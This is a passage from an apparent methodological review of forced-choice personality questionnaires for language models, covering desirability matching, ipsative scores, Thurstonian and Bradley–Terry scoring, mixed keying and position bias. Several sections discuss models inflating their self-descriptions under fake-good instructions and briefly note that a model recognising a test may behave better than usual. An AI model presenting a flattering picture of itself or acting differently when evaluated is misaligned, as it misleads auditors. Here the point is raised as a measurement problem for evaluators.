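Pavlov and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well two statements' ratings agree within each rater, and they provide code for several measures of this agreement. In their own data, matching statements by their average ratings produced blocks with fairly poor agreement. The simplest way to see the idea is to find the size of the gap between two statements' ratings for each rater, then average those sizes. The result is 0 for A and B and 6 for A and C.

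People sometimes disagree about which answer is desirable. Kleinbub and Seitz cite a study in which students imagined applying for a bachelor's degree in psychology. Psychology students faked lower neuroticism, while students of other subjects faked higher neuroticism. Averaging desirability ratings across both groups could make worry look like a neutral trait in an applicant, even though each group had a clear view of the right answer.

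In the LLM inventory, the statement about tax money for artists may have this problem. Its score of 4.90 is almost neutral, but people with different politics could easily disagree about it. The two models may have rated it near the middle because they avoid taking sides. Okada and colleagues removed the voting statements partly because of their political content but kept this one.

Disagreement between the two models can also affect the matching. Their ratings correlate at 0.993, but by the same calculation as before, one model's rating still typically differs by about a third of a point from the rating predicted from the other's. This is about twice the largest gap for any pair in the inventory. A pair matched on the average of both models may therefore not match for either one. The existing ratings are enough to check where this happens, by calculating each pair's gap separately for GPT-5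 and Gemini.

### When the respondent judges desirability differently

Even if all raters agree, their ratings may not fit the situation in which respondents take the test. Wetzel and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Converse and colleagues collected desirability ratings for people in general, job applicants, real estate applicants and police applicants, and built a questionnaire from each set. When participants faked their answers as if applying to the police, the questionnaires based on ratings for job applicants and real estate applicants were about as hard to fake as the one made for the police. The questionnaire based on ratings for people in general was easier to fake. The ratings apparently had to match the kind of situation, but not the exact job.

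The instruction to rate desirability "for an adult person" is general, and two statements that are similarly desirable for an adult may not be for a tutor or a medical assistant. Okada and colleagues advise collecting new ratings for other languages, cultures and domains. To check whether an existing inventory suits a new setting, a researcher can describe that setting in the rating prompt, repeat the ratings and recalculate the desirability gap in each pair.

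The instruction fits a model that plays a human persona, as in the experiment with this inventory. It fits less well when the model answers as itself, because some traits good in a person are odd or unwelcome in an AI. The inventory pairs "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07. Users expect an AI assistant to do tasks promptly, but developers might not want it to claim friendships. The inventory also pairs "Keep others at a distance" (2.70) with "Am filled with doubts about things" (2.72). Constant doubt sounds unpleasant in a person, but an AI that admits to doubt may seem honest, so the second statement could be more flattering for an AI.

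Researchers could test this by replacing "an adult person" in the prompt with "an AI assistant" and changing nothing else. They would need to compare the changes within each pair, because a pair would still match if both statements became less desirable by the same amount. Some statements, such as "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", may make so little sense for an AI that they would be unsuitable whatever their desirability ratings.

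A model may also rank the statements by desirability differently from the models that rated them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated the statements and responded to them in the experiment, so the ratings partly reflect their own judgement. The experiment also included three Claude models, none of which rated the statements. Human ratings would not solve this problem, because a model trying to look good has to rely on its own idea of what people like.

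The remedy is to have the model under test rate all the statements with the original prompt, which shows how large the gaps in desirability are by its own standards. Wetzel and colleagues suggest a more sensitive method for human experts, which would also work here. Raters see both statements together and say whether one is more desirable or they are equal. A researcher should do this in a new session, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers, and in both orders, so that a preference for the first position is not mistaken for a judgement about the content.

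The researcher can then repeat Schulte and colleagues' analysis with the model's own ratings. If the model's answers under a fake-good instruction shift towards the statements it rated higher, those pairs still give it a flattering option. The researcher can return those statements to the pool and use the optimisation program to pair them again with the new scores.

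## Scoring comparative answers

The simplest way to score a forced-choice questionnaire is to give a trait one point each time one of its statements is chosen. The resulting scores are ipsative, so they can't show whether one respondent has more of a trait than another. Statistical models of choice can recover some of that information, but they need many varied respondents, which are hard to find among language models.

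### Counting choices

Suppose a questionnaire has six pairs, with every combination of conscientiousness, openness and extraversion appearing twice, and all the statements are positively keyed. Ann and Ben both answer by always choosing the statement for their stronger trait. Their true levels are in standard deviations from the population average:

| | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion | Total |
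|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's true level | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ann's points | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben's true level | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Ben's points | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Ann is two standard deviations above Ben on every trait, but their scores are the same. Everyone's points add up to 6, so a score on one trait can rise only if a score on another falls. If Ann switched one answer from conscientiousness to openness, she would have 3 points on each.

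To say that one language model is more agreeable than another, researchers need normative scores, which put all respondents on a common scale.

The fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. Brown, in *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, a doctoral thesis from 2010, explains why. If the scores on D traits always add up to the same number, the variance of their sum is zero. That variance equals the variances of the separate scores plus the covariances between them. If every score has variance σ² and the average correlation is r, then

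Dσ² + D(D − 1)rσ² = 0, so r = −1/(D − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −1 for two traits, −0.33 for four, −0.25 for the Big Five and −0.03 for thirty, whatever the respondents are like. In people, the Big Five tend to correlate positively once neuroticism is reversed. The human correlations that Okada and colleagues used to generate their personas average about 0.31, so fully ipsative scores could not reproduce them.

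The fixed total also distorts correlations with behaviour. Its covariance with any outside measure is zero, so the covariances of the traits with that measure must sum to zero. If language models that score higher on conscientiousness finish more tasks, then scores on at least one other trait must correlate negatively with task completion, even if that trait has nothing to do with finishing tasks.

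Measuring more traits reduces these problems. With five unrelated traits, about one person in 16 is above average on all of them or below average on all, and counts badly misrepresent such people. Brown reports that with thirty unrelated traits, the proportion is below one in 100 million. Most questionnaires for language models measure only a few traits.

### From utilities to a probability

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that infer an unobserved trait from a respondent's answers and the properties of each question. Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published Thurstonian IRT, which applies IRT to forced choice and builds on a 1927 theory by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in 2011. Thurstone proposed that each option's utility, or value to the person choosing, varies, and that the person picks the option with the higher utility at that moment.

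Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, write the utility of statement i as

tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢηₐ + εᵢ

where

- tᵢ is how well the statement fits the respondent at the moment of choosing;
- μᵢ is the statement's average utility across all respondents;
- λᵢ is its loading, or how strongly its utility depends on the trait it measures;
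- ηₐ is the respondent's level on that trait, a, in standard deviations from the average;
- εᵢ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of ψᵢ², which covers everything else that affects how well the statement fits.

Suppose the respondent compares statement i with statement k, which measures trait b. The difference in utility is

tᵢ − tₖ = (μᵢ − μₖ) + λᵢηₐ − λₖη_b + (εᵢ − εₖ)

and the respondent chooses i if this is above zero. Researchers usually replace μᵢ − μₖ with −γ. The threshold γ is how far the trait terms must favour i before the respondent is more likely than not to choose it. The two noise terms are independent, so their difference has a variance of ψᵢ² + ψₖ². The probability of choosing i is therefore

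P(i over k) = Φ((−γ + λᵢηₐ − λₖη_b) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If both loadings are 1, the threshold γ is 0 and the total noise variance is 1, a respondent with a level of 1 on trait a and 0 on trait b chooses statement i over statement k with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. A respondent with a level of 0 on both traits chooses it with probability 0.50. If statement k is generally more attractive, so that γ is 0.5, the first respondent's probability falls to Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

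Brown uses the same total noise variance of 1 for questionnaires made of pairs. The answers to a pair depend only on the sum of the two items' noise variances, so they don't determine each variance separately, and Brown sets each to 0.5.

Loadings of 1 are unrealistically high. Schulte and colleagues found an average loading of about 0.5 in the norming sample of the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire. If utilities have a variance of 1, a loading of 0.5 leaves a noise variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for each statement. The same respondent then chooses statement i with probability Φ(0.5/√1.5) = 0.66. A difference of one standard deviation between two traits therefore raises this probability only from 50% to 66%, so a questionnaire needs many pairs.

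The formula also explains why most forced-choice questionnaires pair statements from different traits. If both statements measure the same trait, the trait terms reduce to (λᵢ − λₖ)η, which is close to zero when the loadings are similar. Brown gives the example of "My paperwork is always in order" and "I am always on top of my paperwork" in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*. Tidy people agree with both statements and untidy people with neither, so people in either group have to choose more or less at random.

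### Estimating the scores

To use the formula, researchers first estimate the loadings and thresholds from many respondents' answers. They then find the trait levels that best explain each respondent's choices, taking into account how common those levels are in the population. A choice between two statements with high loadings changes the scores more than a choice between two with low loadings, whereas counting gives one point for either.

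Because the calculation includes the population, it pulls scores towards the average when the answers contain little information. A language model that answers at random tends to score near zero on every trait, which a reader could mistake for a balanced personality.

If every respondent finds statement i more flattering than statement k and leans towards it by the same amount, μᵢ is higher for everyone. The threshold absorbs this difference, so the trait scores stay the same. This is useful for comparing respondents, but it also hides any socially desirable responding that they all share.

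Okada and colleagues used the same thresholds for honest and fake-good answers, so the thresholds can't account for a preference that appears only under the fake-good instruction. Such a preference changes the trait scores if it favours some traits over others. Their method can therefore detect extra self-flattery under that instruction, but not self-flattery that all the language models show equally under both instructions.

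### Rankings and graded answers

A ranking is a set of paired comparisons, and the formula applies to each of them. A block of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a block of four has six. When respondents mark only the most and least fitting of four statements, researchers learn five of the six, because the two middle statements are not ranked against each other.

The comparisons within a block are not independent. If statement A happens to fit unusually well, it is more likely to be chosen over both B and C, because the same noise term εₐ enters both comparisons. Thurstonian IRT accounts for this dependence when estimating the loadings and thresholds. Brown ignores it when estimating individual scores, on the grounds that the effect is negligible.

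This way of treating rankings helped Brown shorten a commercial test, the Occupational Personality Questionnaire. The test had 104 blocks of four statements, took 50 to 60 minutes and drew complaints that it was demanding. Brown found that about three quarters of the statements were enough for precise scores, so one statement was removed from each block. This cut the comparisons per block from six to three.

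When respondents compare pairs separately instead of ranking the statements, they can choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, explain that such circular choices require an extra noise term for each comparison, so the denominator becomes √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ² + ω²). A language model that sees each pair in a new session could easily give circular answers. In Okada and colleagues' inventory, each statement appears in only one pair, so circular choices can't occur and the researchers can't check for them.

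For graded answers, one threshold per pair is not enough. Okada and colleagues' seven-point scale needs six, in increasing order from κ₁ to κ₆, to mark the boundaries between neighbouring answers. Let d be the part of the utility difference that comes from the traits, right statement minus left, divided by √2 to keep its scale similar to that of a single rating. The probability of answering k or higher is

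P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − κₖ₋₁))), for k = 2 to 7

This is a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as Φ. Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If d is 0, the respondent favours the right-hand statement (an answer of 5, 6 or 7) with probability 0.38, favours the left-hand one equally often, and answers 4 with probability 0.24. If d is 1, the probability of favouring the right-hand statement rises to 0.62 and the probability of a 4 falls to 0.20.

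A graded answer contains more information than a simple choice, but Schulte and colleagues point out that it also brings back response habits, such as preferring the middle or the ends of the scale. In Okada and colleagues' version, each pair has its own thresholds, which are the same for every respondent. If one language model tends to give extreme answers and another tends to give 4s, the formula has no term for that difference in habit, so the first model appears to have a more uneven personality. The formula also has no term for a preference for the left or right position, although researchers can add one.

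### Ideal points and Bradley–Terry

Thurstonian IRT assumes that a positively keyed statement fits respondents better the higher they are on the trait. This is reasonable for "I pay attention to details" but not for "My attention to detail is about average", which fits people in the middle best. Ideal-point models handle such statements by giving each one a location on the trait. The closer a respondent is to that location, the better the statement fits.

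The best-known ideal-point method for forced choice is the multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model (MUPP), which Stark and colleagues published in 2005. It treats a choice as two separate judgements. A respondent chooses i over k by accepting i and rejecting k. If Pᵢ and Pₖ are the probabilities of accepting each statement on its own, then

P(i over k) = Pᵢ(1 − Pₖ) / (Pᵢ(1 − Pₖ) + Pₖ(1 − Pᵢ))

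With Pᵢ = 0.8 and Pₖ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. Accepting both or rejecting both doesn't settle the choice, so the formula leaves those cases out.

In *Though Forced, Still Valid*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that, in people, forced-choice MUPP scores were about as reliable as single-statement scores, agreed closely with them and predicted relevant outcomes similarly well. However, researchers usually estimate the statements' properties from single-statement answers before building the pairs. With language models, those answers would contain the flattery and habits in using the rating scale that forced choice is meant to avoid.

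Bradley–Terry scoring, a method from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings, is simpler. Each option has a strength s, and

P(i over k) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sₖ)

MUPP has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model if a statement's strength is its odds of acceptance, P/(1 − P). In the example, the odds are 4 and 1, and 4/(4 + 1) is again 0.80. However, MUPP derives these odds from the respondent's traits, while basic Bradley–Terry scoring estimates each strength directly from wins and losses, without using traits or loadings.

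Bradley–Terry scoring can put options on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. Okada and colleagues' thirty pairs share no statements, so it could not put all sixty statements on one scale. A researcher could instead estimate a strength for each of the five traits. If every pair of traits were compared equally often and all the statements were positively keyed, this would rank the traits in the same order as counting how often each was chosen.

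The strengths are also only relative, because doubling all of them leaves every probability the same. Bradley–Terry scoring is therefore better for measuring what a single respondent prefers, such as which outcomes a language model would choose, than for measuring how much of a trait the respondent has.

### What the modelling buys in practice

Schulte and colleagues simulated respondents with known traits to test how much Thurstonian IRT improves on counting. Samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 respondents. The questionnaires measured between 5 and 30 traits with blocks of three statements, and each trait appeared in nine blocks. Loadings were either high (0.65 to 0.95) or realistic (0.5 on average). They calculated reliability the same way as Escudero and colleagues.

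Thurstonian scores reached a reliability of 0.80 or more when loadings were high and the questionnaire either measured at least ten traits or mixed positively and negatively keyed statements. With realistic loadings, their reliability stayed below 0.80. They were more reliable than counts in most conditions, but never by more than 0.10.

Scores for individual respondents had large errors. Schulte and colleagues studied realistic questionnaires whose statements were all keyed in the same direction. Even with 30 traits and 1,000 respondents, Thurstonian scores had a typical error of 0.46 standard deviations. The 95% interval for an average person ran from −0.90 to 0.90, a range that contains 63% of the population. Counts had a typical error of 0.67, and their interval ran from −1.31 to 1.31, which contains about 81% of the population. With only five traits, the two methods had similar typical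 errors.

These results are discouraging for short Big Five questionnaires. A trait that appears in nine blocks of three is compared 18 times, while each trait in Okada and colleagues' inventory is compared only 12 times. Graded answers make up for some of the difference, but the simulations don't show how much.

Pairing statements better may help a little. Escudero and colleagues obtained more reliable scores when they took loadings into account, but Schulte and colleagues saw no improvement when they grouped statements with very different loadings. The results may differ because Escudero and colleagues selected statements from a much larger pool, so their search could also leave out the least informative ones.

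In real data, Thurstonian scores agree fairly well with Likert scores for the same traits. Schulte and colleagues cite three studies with average correlations of 0.62, 0.76 and 0.79, which means the two formats share about 38% to 62% of their variance. Measurement error in both formats lowers these figures. Some disagreement is also desirable when Likert self-ratings are flattering, because forced-choice scores that matched them exactly would not have corrected the bias.

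Predicting behaviour is a better test, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*, Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019) scored the same answers both ways and compared the scores with job performance. The questionnaire measured ten traits using 20 blocks of three statements matched on desirability. Fisher and colleagues estimated the loadings and thresholds from 12,018 people, then scored 613 employees in 11 marketing and sales jobs. Experts chose the relevant traits for each job, and the researchers combined the scores on those traits.

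The counts correlated with job performance at 0.38 on average, after correcting for unreliable performance measures and the restricted range of employees. The Thurstonian scores correlated at 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.15. Counts did better in 10 of the 11 jobs.

One reason may be that all the statements in each block were keyed in the same direction, which gives Thurstonian IRT little information about a person's overall level. Another may be how Fisher and colleagues combined the traits. With counts, the combined score rises when a person prefers job-relevant statements to the others in a block, and that preference may be what predicts performance. The Thurstonian scores for the relevant traits correlated positively with one another, so combining them added less new information. Combining the traits can't explain the whole result, because the Thurstonian scores for individual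 traits also predicted performance less well in eight of the 11 jobs.

The study covers only one commercial test, which its developers designed to be scored by counting, and some of the jobs had only 15 to 30 employees. Other studies have found different results. Fisher and colleagues cite one of 219 call centre workers in which Thurstonian scores predicted bonuses better than counts did, by an average of 0.09. In another, of 417 students, Thurstonian scores had no advantage in predicting outcomes outside work. Jansen and Schulze argue that Thurstonian scoring of blocks gives biased results.

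Thurstonian IRT is therefore well supported in theory, but its advantage is modest in simulations and uncertain in practice. Since counting takes no extra work, researchers who use Thurstonian scores for language models could also report counts and check which better predicts what the models do.

### Language models as respondents

When people take a test, each person is one respondent, but with language models, a respondent could be a model, a persona that a model plays, or one of many repeated answers from the same model. This choice determines what the loadings and thresholds mean.

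Okada and colleagues treated each combination of model, persona and instruction as a respondent, so nine models, 50 personas and two instructions gave 900 completed questionnaires in each format. Most of the variation in traits comes from the persona descriptions, so a statement's loading mainly measures how closely the answers to it follow the description in the prompt. The loading might be different when models answer as themselves.

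The 900 questionnaires are not independent, because all nine models played the same 50 personas, each under both instructions. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the links between questionnaires from the same persona. They also used one set of loadings and thresholds for all nine models, which assumes that a statement works the same way in GPT-5 nano as in Claude Opus 4.5. Estimating the loadings separately for each developer's models would test that assumption.

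Using only the models as respondents would not work, because there are too few of them. Okada and colleagues' graded inventory has 60 loadings and 180 thresholds, and nine models have 45 trait scores between them, which makes 285 unknowns. If the models answered 30 pairs each, they would provide only 270 answers.

Repeating the questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. Running each of the nine models a hundred times would again give 900 completed questionnaires, but from only nine different profiles. To estimate a loading, researchers have to see how answers change as the trait changes, and more runs only show more precisely how the same nine models answer.

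Software would still produce scores from so little data, because Bayesian methods combine the answers with prior assumptions about the loadings, thresholds and traits. Okada and colleagues also use such assumptions. For example, they assume that the five traits are uncorrelated, although they built correlations into their personas. The answers from 900 questionnaires can outweigh many of the assumptions, but with only nine questionnaires the assumptions would largely determine the scores.

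Loadings estimated from people may not hold for language models, so personas are the more practical solution. However, 50 profiles may be too few. In Schulte and colleagues' simulations, precision still improved in some conditions between 100 and 300 respondents and changed little beyond 300.

Even a well-estimated normative score only places a respondent relative to the others in the analysis. Okada and colleagues set each trait's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 across all completed questionnaires, half of which came from models trying to make a good impression. A score of 0 on agreeableness is therefore the average for that sample, not the human average or a neutral level, and adding other models or personas could shift that average.

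A researcher with only a few models and no personas can report how often each model chose each statement and use those counts to rank the traits within each model.

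## Why matched pairs lose the overall level of a profile

A personality profile has a shape (which traits are higher than others) and an overall level (the average of all the traits). The level shows how favourable a profile is only if every trait is scored so that higher is more desirable, so this section often uses emotional stability instead of its reverse, neuroticism. Forced-choice pairs measure the shape well. To measure the level, they have to pair positively keyed statements with negatively keyed ones, but then one answer is usually obviously more flattering.

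### Differences and sums

In the Thurstonian model, a choice between two statements depends on λₐηₐ − λ_bη_b, the difference between each trait level times its loading. Adding the same amount c to both traits changes this difference by c(λₐ − λ_b), which is zero if the loadings are equal. The table shows how likely three respondents are to choose the statement for trait a, with a threshold of 0 and a total noise variance of 1:

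| Levels on traits a and b | Loadings 1 and 1 | Loadings 1 and 0.6 | Loadings 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The respondent who scores 2 and 1 on the two traits is one standard deviation higher on both than the respondent who scores 1 and 0. With equal loadings, both respondents have the same probability of choosing each statement in a pair, so no number of such pairs could distinguish them. Pairs with unequal loadings recover a little of the difference.

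The last column shows a mixed-keyed pair, in which the statement for trait b is negatively keyed. It separates the two respondents clearly, but it can't distinguish a profile of 1 and 0 from the opposite profile, 0 and 1. A questionnaire needs both kinds of pair because equally keyed pairs measure the difference between two traits, while mixed-keyed pairs measure their sum.

Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, works out how much each kind of pair contributes. The measure is Fisher information, which is higher the more precisely the answers determine a quantity. If every utility has a variance of 1, a pair with loadings λ₁ and λ₂ provides at most

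information about the average of the two traits = (λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)

information about their difference = (λ₁ + λ₂)² / (4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²))

With loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.49 for the difference but only 0.04 for the average. If the second statement is negatively keyed, with a loading of −0.6, this gives 0.01 for the difference and 1.96 for the average. One mixed-keyed pair is therefore as useful for measuring the average as 49 equally keyed pairs.

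Bürkner proves that, in a balanced design, scores are most precise when half the pairs are mixed-keyed. In an example with five traits, 20 pairs and loadings of up to 0.8, the typical error per trait was 0.37 standard deviations for the best mixed design and 0.73 for the best design without mixed keying.

Graded answers do not solve the problem. By Bürkner's estimate, a simple choice between matched statements captures about 13% of the information in the underlying preference, while a five-point scale captures about 65%. But the preference is the difference between the two statements' utilities, so if the loadings are equal, it contains no information about the overall level, however finely respondents report it.

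Scoring software still produces a score for every trait, and these scores can be averaged. When Schulte and colleagues simulated questionnaires with equally keyed blocks, the averages correlated with the respondents' true averages at no more than 0.85, even with 30 traits and high loadings. Most of the information about level seemed to come from the correlations between traits, which the model uses to estimate what the answers don't determine. When the simulated traits were uncorrelated, the averages were much less accurate and adding traits did not help. Okada and colleagues assume uncorrelated traits in their model, so their scores can't use information from trait correlations.

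### Why mixed-keyed pairs are easy to fake

The statements in the earlier example of a badly matched pair, "Pay attention to details" and "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", are keyed in opposite directions. Someone who is both careful and curious would choose the statement about details, and someone who is neither would choose the one about abstract ideas. An honest answer therefore depends partly on the respondent's overall level, but anyone trying to impress would choose the statement about details.

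In most mixed-keyed pairs, one statement is more flattering than the other, because the high end of most traits is also the desirable end. If nearly everyone picks the flattering statement, the pair provides almost no information about anyone. Bürkner calls this a paradox for high-stakes tests. Test developers can include mixed-keyed pairs and risk fakers making them useless, or leave them out and get inaccurate scores.

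### The thirty pairs for language models

The inventory by Okada and colleagues seems to avoid this conflict, because 12 of its 30 pairs are mixed-keyed and still closely matched. This is possible because neuroticism is the only Big Five trait whose high end is undesirable. In one pair, for example, "Get stressed out easily" is positively keyed for neuroticism and "Find it difficult to get down to work" is negatively keyed for conscientiousness, but both statements are unflattering.

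All 12 of these pairs contain a neuroticism statement, so reversing neuroticism into emotional stability leaves none of the 30 pairs mixed. Sixteen pairs then join two positively keyed statements, and 14 join two negatively keyed ones. This breakdown comes from an analysis of the table of pairs published by Okada and colleagues, who do not report it themselves.

The reversal changes only the labels, since conscientiousness plus neuroticism is the same quantity as conscientiousness minus emotional stability. The 12 pairs measure the sum of a desirable trait and an undesirable one. Schulte and colleagues write that switching between neuroticism and emotional stability "only relocates the problem", and Bürkner makes the same point.

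Suppose all of a model's traits shift by an amount s in the desirable direction, so that neuroticism falls by s. Both statements then fit the model better in 16 of the pairs and worse in the other 14. The difference between the two statements' utilities changes only by s times the difference between their loadings, so with equal loadings the model would give exactly the same answers as before. The real loadings are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the inventory probably detects some of the shift, but it is less sensitive to this kind of change than to any other.

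The rule that at least 40% of the pairs had to be mixed-keyed did not prevent this, because it counted neuroticism in its original direction. Applying the rule after the reversal would have forced the program to look for pairs in which a desirable end and an undesirable end are about equally attractive. Such pairs require nearly neutral statements, and only four of the inventory's 60 statements have desirability scores between 4 and 6. All four are negatively keyed.

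### What a small shift can mean

A model told to make a good impression may raise its scores on all the desirable traits together. If it raises conscientiousness by 1.6 standard deviations, emotional stability by 1.4, agreeableness by 1.2, extraversion by 1.0 and openness by 0.8, the average rise is 1.2. Equally keyed pairs with equal loadings capture only the differences from that average. The five shifts would therefore appear as 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, and a large rise across the whole profile would look like a slight change in its shape.

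Okada and colleagues found a much smaller shift toward flattering answers with matched pairs than with Likert items. The models may have flattered themselves less because neither statement in a pair would make them look better than the other. Or they may have inflated their self-descriptions just as much, but in a direction that these pairs barely measure. The size of the shift alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

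Averaging over personas can hide even more of the effect of faking. Suppose one persona is high on conscientiousness and low on openness, and another has the opposite profile. If both fake the same high level on both traits, neither still prefers the conscientiousness statement or the openness statement in a pair. The first persona's answers move towards openness and the second's towards conscientiousness, so the average shift is zero even though the faked answers no longer contain any information about either persona. Researchers can detect this by correlating the fake-good scores with the assigned profiles.

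Matched pairs remove real differences in level in the same way as faked ones. If a developer made a model more diligent, more considerate and calmer by similar amounts, its answers to these pairs might not change. They also might not change if the model became similarly worse on every trait, which would matter more in a safety audit. Losing the level doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model is more diligent than sociable, because that depends on the shape of the profile.

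A test can recover the assigned personas well without measuring their overall level. The personas' traits are correlated, so some personas are more favourable overall than others, and this shared level accounts for about 45% of the variation in the traits. If a test measured every difference between traits perfectly but gave all personas the same average, its scores would still correlate with the assigned levels at about 0.74 on each trait, given the correlations that Okada and colleagues used. That meets their standard for strong recovery, which is 0.70 or more.

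A better check is to average each persona's five assigned traits, with neuroticism reversed, and correlate the result with the average of its estimated scores. Schulte and colleagues used this measure in their simulations. Okada and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate it for both formats. They could also write new personas with the same shape but different levels and see whether the scores distinguish them.

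### Accepting some mismatch

One reply to the paradox is that a questionnaire may not need many mixed-keyed blocks. Researchers tested this on people with four questionnaires, each of which grouped the same 60 statements, measuring six traits, into 20 blocks of three. 2,147 people answered one questionnaire honestly and also responded to the same statements as Likert items. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job.

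| Version | Mixed-keyed blocks | Average desirability gap on a 5-point scale | Average rise when faking, in standard deviations | Average correlation with honest Likert scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Likert items | – | – | 0.47 | – |

The last two columns are corrected for unreliability. Increasing the number of mixed-keyed blocks from three to six brought the scores much closer to the Likert scores and hardly widened the desirability gap, but scores rose somewhat more when people faked. Version 4, which had the poorest matching, was easier to fake than the Likert items, perhaps because an undesirable statement makes the desirable one beside it stand out.

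Version 2 looks like a reasonable compromise, but two of these measures are hard to interpret. Closer agreement with Likert scores is an improvement only to the extent that those scores are accurate. Likert scores predicted other self-ratings better than any forced-choice version did, but had no clear advantage in predicting more objective outcomes such as education and wages. The rise in version 1 may also have been smaller partly because that version was less sensitive, since it had the fewest blocks that could register a rise in every trait.

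Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, argue that mixed keying brings back socially desirable responding together with the level. They imagine Jill, who is equally high on conscientiousness and extraversion, and Jack, who is equally low on both. Neither has a preference between organising schoolbooks and meeting friends. But given a choice between taking on a challenge and spending a nice evening at home, Jill takes the challenge and Jack stays in. Given a choice between skipping homework and going to an exciting club, Jill goes to the club and Jack skips his homework. The mixed choices reveal their levels, but Jack could easily answer like Jill if he wanted to impress.

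A simulation tested this idea by using real Likert answers to predict which statements the same people would have chosen in blocks of three. With many blocks and mixed keying, the simulated choices contained the same information about traits as the ratings, including socially desirable responding. The simulation assumes that people choose whatever they rated higher, so any flattery in the ratings carries over to the choices. Real respondents might answer differently when they see the statements together. Still, any self-report questionnaire that registers a real rise in every trait will also register a faked one.

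Their remedy is to write evaluatively neutral statements, similar to those Wu and Yang tried to produce with a language model, so that both ends of a trait sound about equally desirable. Test writers could then mix keyings without creating an obvious best answer, and Likert items would become less flattering too. But neutral wording may leave out important content for some traits, such as cruelty, which is difficult to describe accurately without making it sound bad.

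### Unequal loadings, more traits and anchors

A questionnaire with only equally keyed pairs can still recover some of a profile's overall level if each pair joins a statement with a high loading to one with a low loading. However, the low-loading statement then provides little information about its own trait. If its loading is zero, the choice depends partly on something the questionnaire does not measure. Bürkner also suspects that statements with very different loadings are harder to match on desirability.

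Measuring more traits makes people's scores more accurate, as it does when scores are simple counts. In Bürkner's calculations, questionnaires with up to five traits and small loading differences gave the least accurate scores to people with unusually high or low averages across traits, pulling their scores towards the middle. This pattern was much weaker with ten or more traits. However, in a test of fixed length, each additional trait leaves fewer pairs for the others.

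This remedy is less promising for detecting faking in language models. It works because a uniformly high profile becomes rarer as the number of traits grows, but a model that raises every trait to make a good impression produces that profile. Using the correlations between traits to fill in the level has the same problem, since both methods rely on what is usual among honest respondents and can misjudge respondents who depart from it.

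Combining several remedies can, in theory, make equally keyed pairs accurate enough to compare people. In Bürkner's example, reliability can exceed 0.80 with 90 pairs, a five-point scale, ten traits (some of them negatively correlated), an average loading of 0.8 and loading differences of 0.2. The inventory for language models has a finer scale but only 30 pairs and five traits, and loadings in ordinary human questionnaires average closer to 0.5.

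A more direct solution is to add a few absolute questions, which respondents answer without comparing statements. Xiao, Liu and Li (2017), in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, simulated questionnaires that combine forced-choice blocks with Likert items. The blocks provide the shape of the profile, and the Likert items anchor its level. Xiao and colleagues specify that the Likert items should have low social desirability, so that respondents have little reason to distort their answers.

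For language models, the anchors would bring back the lean towards one end of the rating scale that Meyer and colleagues found. Balanced keying would cancel this lean but wouldn't correct for any self-flattering answers. Because a few items would largely determine the level of the whole profile, an error in them could shift every trait score at once.

Researchers could instead estimate the overall level from behaviour, for example by measuring how often a model finishes a tedious task without cutting corners. Such tests take more resources than a questionnaire, and each covers only part of a trait. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than usual, but to score well it would have to do the work rather than just describe itself as diligent.

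## Telling a real choice from a position habit

Position bias is the habit of choosing whichever statement comes first or carries the letter A, regardless of its content. Matching statements on desirability can encourage this bias by removing one of the main reasons to prefer one over the other.

### How a small push decides a close pair

In the Thurstonian model, the chance of choosing a statement depends on d, the amount by which its utility exceeds the other statement's. Position bias adds a push p towards whichever statement comes first. With a total noise variance of 1,

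P(chosen when shown first) = Φ(d + p)

P(chosen when shown second) = Φ(d − p)

With a push of 0.5, the results are:

| Utility gap | Shown first | Shown second | Average of both orders | With no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When the gap is 2, the model usually picks the same statement in both orders, but when the gap is 0.1, it usually picks whichever statement comes first.

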